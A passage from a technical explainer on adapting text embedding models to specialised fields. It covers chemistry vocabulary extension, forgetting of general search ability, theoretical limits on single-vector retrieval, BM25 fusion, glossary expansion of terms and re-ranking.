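Setting up a task took a person about ten minutes, and most production runs took 2 to 11 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Even a gain of 1% may be worth that time. Researchers disagree somewhat about whether to use invented data at all. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a 2025 study that advises against it for narrow fields unless real data is very scarce, and recommends good existing datasets with carefully chosen hard negatives instead.

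### Adding words to the vocabulary

If the tokeniser cuts technical terms in the wrong places, one can give it better pieces. Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues (2025), in *ChEmbed*, did this for chemistry. BERT's vocabulary has 994 reserved slots that stand for nothing, and nomic-embed-text-v1, a general embedding model, uses the same vocabulary. The team filled 900 of the slots with chemical word parts:

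| Word | BERT's tokeniser | With the chemical tokens |
|---|---|---|
| chlorofluorocarbon | ch-lor-of-lu-oro-carbon | chloro-fluoro-carbon |
| acetaminophen | ace-tam-ino-ph-en | acet-amino-phen |
| nitrophenylphosphate | ni-tro-ph-en-yl-ph-os-phate | nitrophenyl-phosphate |

They trained the model on 1.7 million pairs, nearly all of them a real chemistry passage with a question that a language model had written for it. The test was to find the right one of 69,457 paragraphs for each of 5,000 questions. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks that count only the first ten results:

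| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Chemical-BERT, without sentence training | 0.096 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.618 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.626 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1, before adaptation | 0.781 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.846 |
| ChEmbed, old vocabulary | 0.879 |
| ChEmbed, new vocabulary | 0.869 to 0.882 |

The training pairs account for nearly all the gain. The range in the last row covers three ways of training the new tokens, two of which did slightly worse than the old vocabulary. The best result came from training only the new tokens' vectors first, then the whole model. This agrees with the earlier finding that a better medical tokeniser made little difference to a model with enough medical text.

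The new tokens did better in a second test. Given a question such as which compounds act as a certain inhibitor, the model had to rank descriptions of 44,887 compounds. Average precision was 0.176 before adaptation, 0.203 after adaptation with the old vocabulary and 0.315 with the new one. But 88% of the correct descriptions contained the exact name of the role. When Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues deleted that name, the score with the new vocabulary fell to 0.091, against 0.052 for the unadapted model. Most of the improvement therefore came from matching names that appeared in both texts. The model had also seen descriptions from this source in training.

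*Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval* (2026) tested chemistry vocabularies of 10,000 to 50,000 tokens in sparse encoders, whose vectors behave rather like word counts. A chemistry vocabulary brought large gains over the general one, as expected in a model where the tokens largely determine what can match. Larger vocabularies split fewer terms, but the best size was 40,000 tokens on one test and only 10,000 on the other. The paper attributes this to rare tokens getting too little training from only 200,000 pairs.

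### What the model forgets

Adapting a model to a specialised field can make it worse at general search. On ten general search tasks, ChEmbed's nDCG@10 fell from 0.544 before training to 0.467 with the old vocabulary and 0.475 with the new one. On two tests of encyclopedia articles about chemistry, the old-vocabulary version's average score fell from 0.728 to 0.672, but these tests have only 27 and 18 questions, too few to establish a loss. The training apparently made the model better at searching chemistry research papers, but not chemistry texts in general.

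Training also changed the scale of the scores. The average cosine between two passages from chemistry papers fell from 0.570 to 0.030, so a team would have to reset its threshold, as with the telecom models.

Forgetting is worst when a model trains on one kind of data after another. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) found severe losses when models trained on whole datasets in sequence, and the best results when every batch mixed several datasets. Mixing generally beat model merging, which averages the weights of separately trained models. But mixing requires the original training data, so merging is a reasonable substitute when that data is missing or too large. *Improving Ad-hoc Search Effectiveness for Conversational Information Retrieval via Model Merging* (2026) reports that training a search model on conversations made it much worse at ordinary search,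 and that merging preserved much of that ability while staying competitive on conversations.

This may not matter to a company that searches only its own pump reports. If its index also holds contracts and emails, the company should test the new model on those too before switching.

### What one vector cannot hold

Better training cannot remove every limit, because each text still gets a single vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derive a minimum length for that vector. Suppose a collection has *n* documents and, for every possible set of *k* of them, there should be some query that ranks exactly this set first, with a lead of at least 2γ over all other documents. The number of dimensions *d* must then satisfy

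$$d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

Each set of documents needs its own query vector. Two query vectors that rank different sets first by a clear margin can't be close together, and a space of *d* dimensions can hold only a limited number of vectors that far apart. For a million documents and a margin of 0.2, the minimum is 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

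These figures are optimistic, because when Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit a test, with no text involved, they needed several times as many dimensions as the formula requires. Extrapolating from small collections, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions would be too few to represent every pair of documents once a collection reaches about 4 million documents.

LIMIT is a test with 50,000 short documents that list what a person likes. Each query asks who likes a particular thing, and two documents answer it. The task is simple, but the embedding models tested, which included Gemini Embedding and Qwen3 Embedding, struggled to place even 20% of the right documents in the first 100, while BM25 was close to perfect.

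The kind of document is a more likely cause of scores this low than the formula or a lack of training. A list of dozens of unrelated likes is an extreme case of varied text, and the vector of a varied text lies far from those of its parts. A patient's list of medicines or the parts list of an engine has the same structure. The formula can't be the reason, because directly adjusted vectors solved a small version of the task, with 46 documents, in 12 dimensions. The real models have 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, and the best of them still found fewer than 60% of the right documents in its first two results. More training didn't help much either. Training another embedding model on similar examples raised the share of right documents in its first ten results only from near zero to 2.8%.

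BM25 works well only when the exact words match. In another version of the small test, Weller and colleagues replaced the things people like with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", and sometimes with scientific names. BM25 lost more than 89% of its score and fell behind most of the embedding models. Qwen3 Embedding lost 38.9%.

### Combining embeddings with BM25

Since the two methods fail on different queries, it makes sense to use both, a set-up known as hybrid search. Their scores are hard to add up because they have different scales. BM25 has no fixed maximum, while E5's cosines crowd between 0.7 and 1.0. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only the ranks:

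$$\text{score}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

The sum runs over the ranked lists, and a document missing from a list scores zero for that list. The conventional constant of 60 makes first place worth only slightly more than second (0.0164 against 0.0161), so a document that both methods rank highly usually beats one that only one method ranks at the top.

Take the query "Plaquenil eye damage" and an embedding model that doesn't know the drug. The ranks are invented:

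| Document | Useful? | BM25 rank | Embedding rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vision loss after two years on Plaquenil" | Yes | 2 | 4 | 0.0318 |
| "Eye damage from welding" | No | 9 | 1 | 0.0309 |
| "Plaquenil prices by pharmacy" | No | 1 | 35 | 0.0269 |
| "Retinal toxicity of hydroxychloroquine" | Yes | None | 2 | 0.0161 |

Fusion ranks a useful document first, whereas each method alone ranks a useless one first. But the paper on hydroxychloroquine, which is the same drug, drops from second place to fourth because BM25 can't find it and so adds nothing to its score.

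Fusion repairs errors that only one method makes. It helps with rare names, part numbers and codes that an embedding fails to distinguish, provided the query contains them. It does little for errors that both methods make. For the query "inlet valve leaking", "outlet valve leaking" will rank high in both lists because it shares most of the query's words and has a similar embedding. A weak method can also worsen the results of a good one, as BM25 does here with the hydroxychloroquine paper.

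The studies above measure BM25 and embeddings separately, and Weller and colleagues leave combining the two to future work, so the case for doing so on specialised text is indirect. It is still fairly good, because BM25 was level with several embedding models on aerospace queries that named the term, but well behind the best model on queries that described the term.

### Spelling out terms

An easy way to supply missing knowledge is to add it to the text. A program looks up each abbreviation or technical term in a glossary and adds the full form, a synonym or a short definition before the model embeds the text. The query becomes "Plaquenil (hydroxychloroquine) eye damage", and BM25 can now find the paper it missed. If BM25 ranks the paper third and nothing else changes, the paper's fused score rises to 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320, which moves it from last place to first.

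In the search results on patient records, matches that depended on an abbreviation scored about 30 points lower with bge-base-en-v1.5 than matches between identical terms. A perfect glossary could at best close that gap, but no study here measured how much of it a real glossary closes.

Expanding abbreviations from a glossary can introduce errors when an abbreviation has more than one meaning. If "MS" stands alone in a table, a program that always expands it to "multiple sclerosis" will give some patients with mitral stenosis, a heart condition, a neurological diagnosis, and the embedding will then represent the wrong disease. It is safer to expand only abbreviations that have one meaning in the collection, or to choose the meaning by department or document type. Long definitions can also make different terms look too similar. If a program adds 20 words to a four-word query, most of the pooled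 vector comes from the definition, so two different valves with similar definitions will get a higher similarity score than before. Keeping the original term beside the definition helps because it preserves exact matches.

None of this touches errors of role or negation. "Evidence of tumour" and "no evidence of tumour" contain no term that needs explaining.

### Reading the pairs together

Correcting those errors requires a model that processes both texts together. In re-ranking, a fast method such as an embedding search fetches perhaps 100 candidates, then a cross-encoder or a large language model processes each one with the query and re-sorts them. Re-ranking 100 candidates takes about half a second at the speed Reimers and Gurevych reported for BERT in 2019, about 5 milliseconds per pair. Scoring a million documents at that speed would take about 80 minutes per query.

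Re-ranking is the natural remedy for confusing inlet and outlet valves, because the model can compare the two words directly. It also suits LIMIT. When Weller and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries of the small version at once, it answered every query correctly. Multi-vector models, which keep a vector for each token, are a compromise that needs less computation than re-ranking. One of them, GTE-ModernColBERT, did much better on LIMIT than the single-vector models but was far from solving it.

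A cross-encoder reads both texts together, which can help it detect a difference, but it must still have learned that the difference matters. Yuksel and colleagues describe cross-encoders as less likely to have problems in new fields. Yet BERT, used as a cross-encoder, was usually wrong about question pairs that shared most of their words, and it did much worse on debate topics it had not been trained on. A small re-ranker trained on web searches may confuse hypothyroidism and hyperthyroidism for the same reasons as an embedding model. A large language model is more likely to work well on specialised text because its training data probably included more about the field, but it costs more per pair.

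A re-ranker also cannot recover a document that the first search missed. If the right passage is among the 100 candidates for 85% of queries, no re-ranker can succeed on more than 85%. The same limit applies to sorting candidates by citations, which helped to find research agendas, and to plagiarism detection, where GPT-4o recognised far fewer disguised papers when it had to search for the source itself. For "pregnancy in the wrong place", Excoffier and colleagues recorded only each model's first choice, so their results don't show whether ectopic pregnancy came second, where a re-ranker could have moved it to first, or several hundred places further down.
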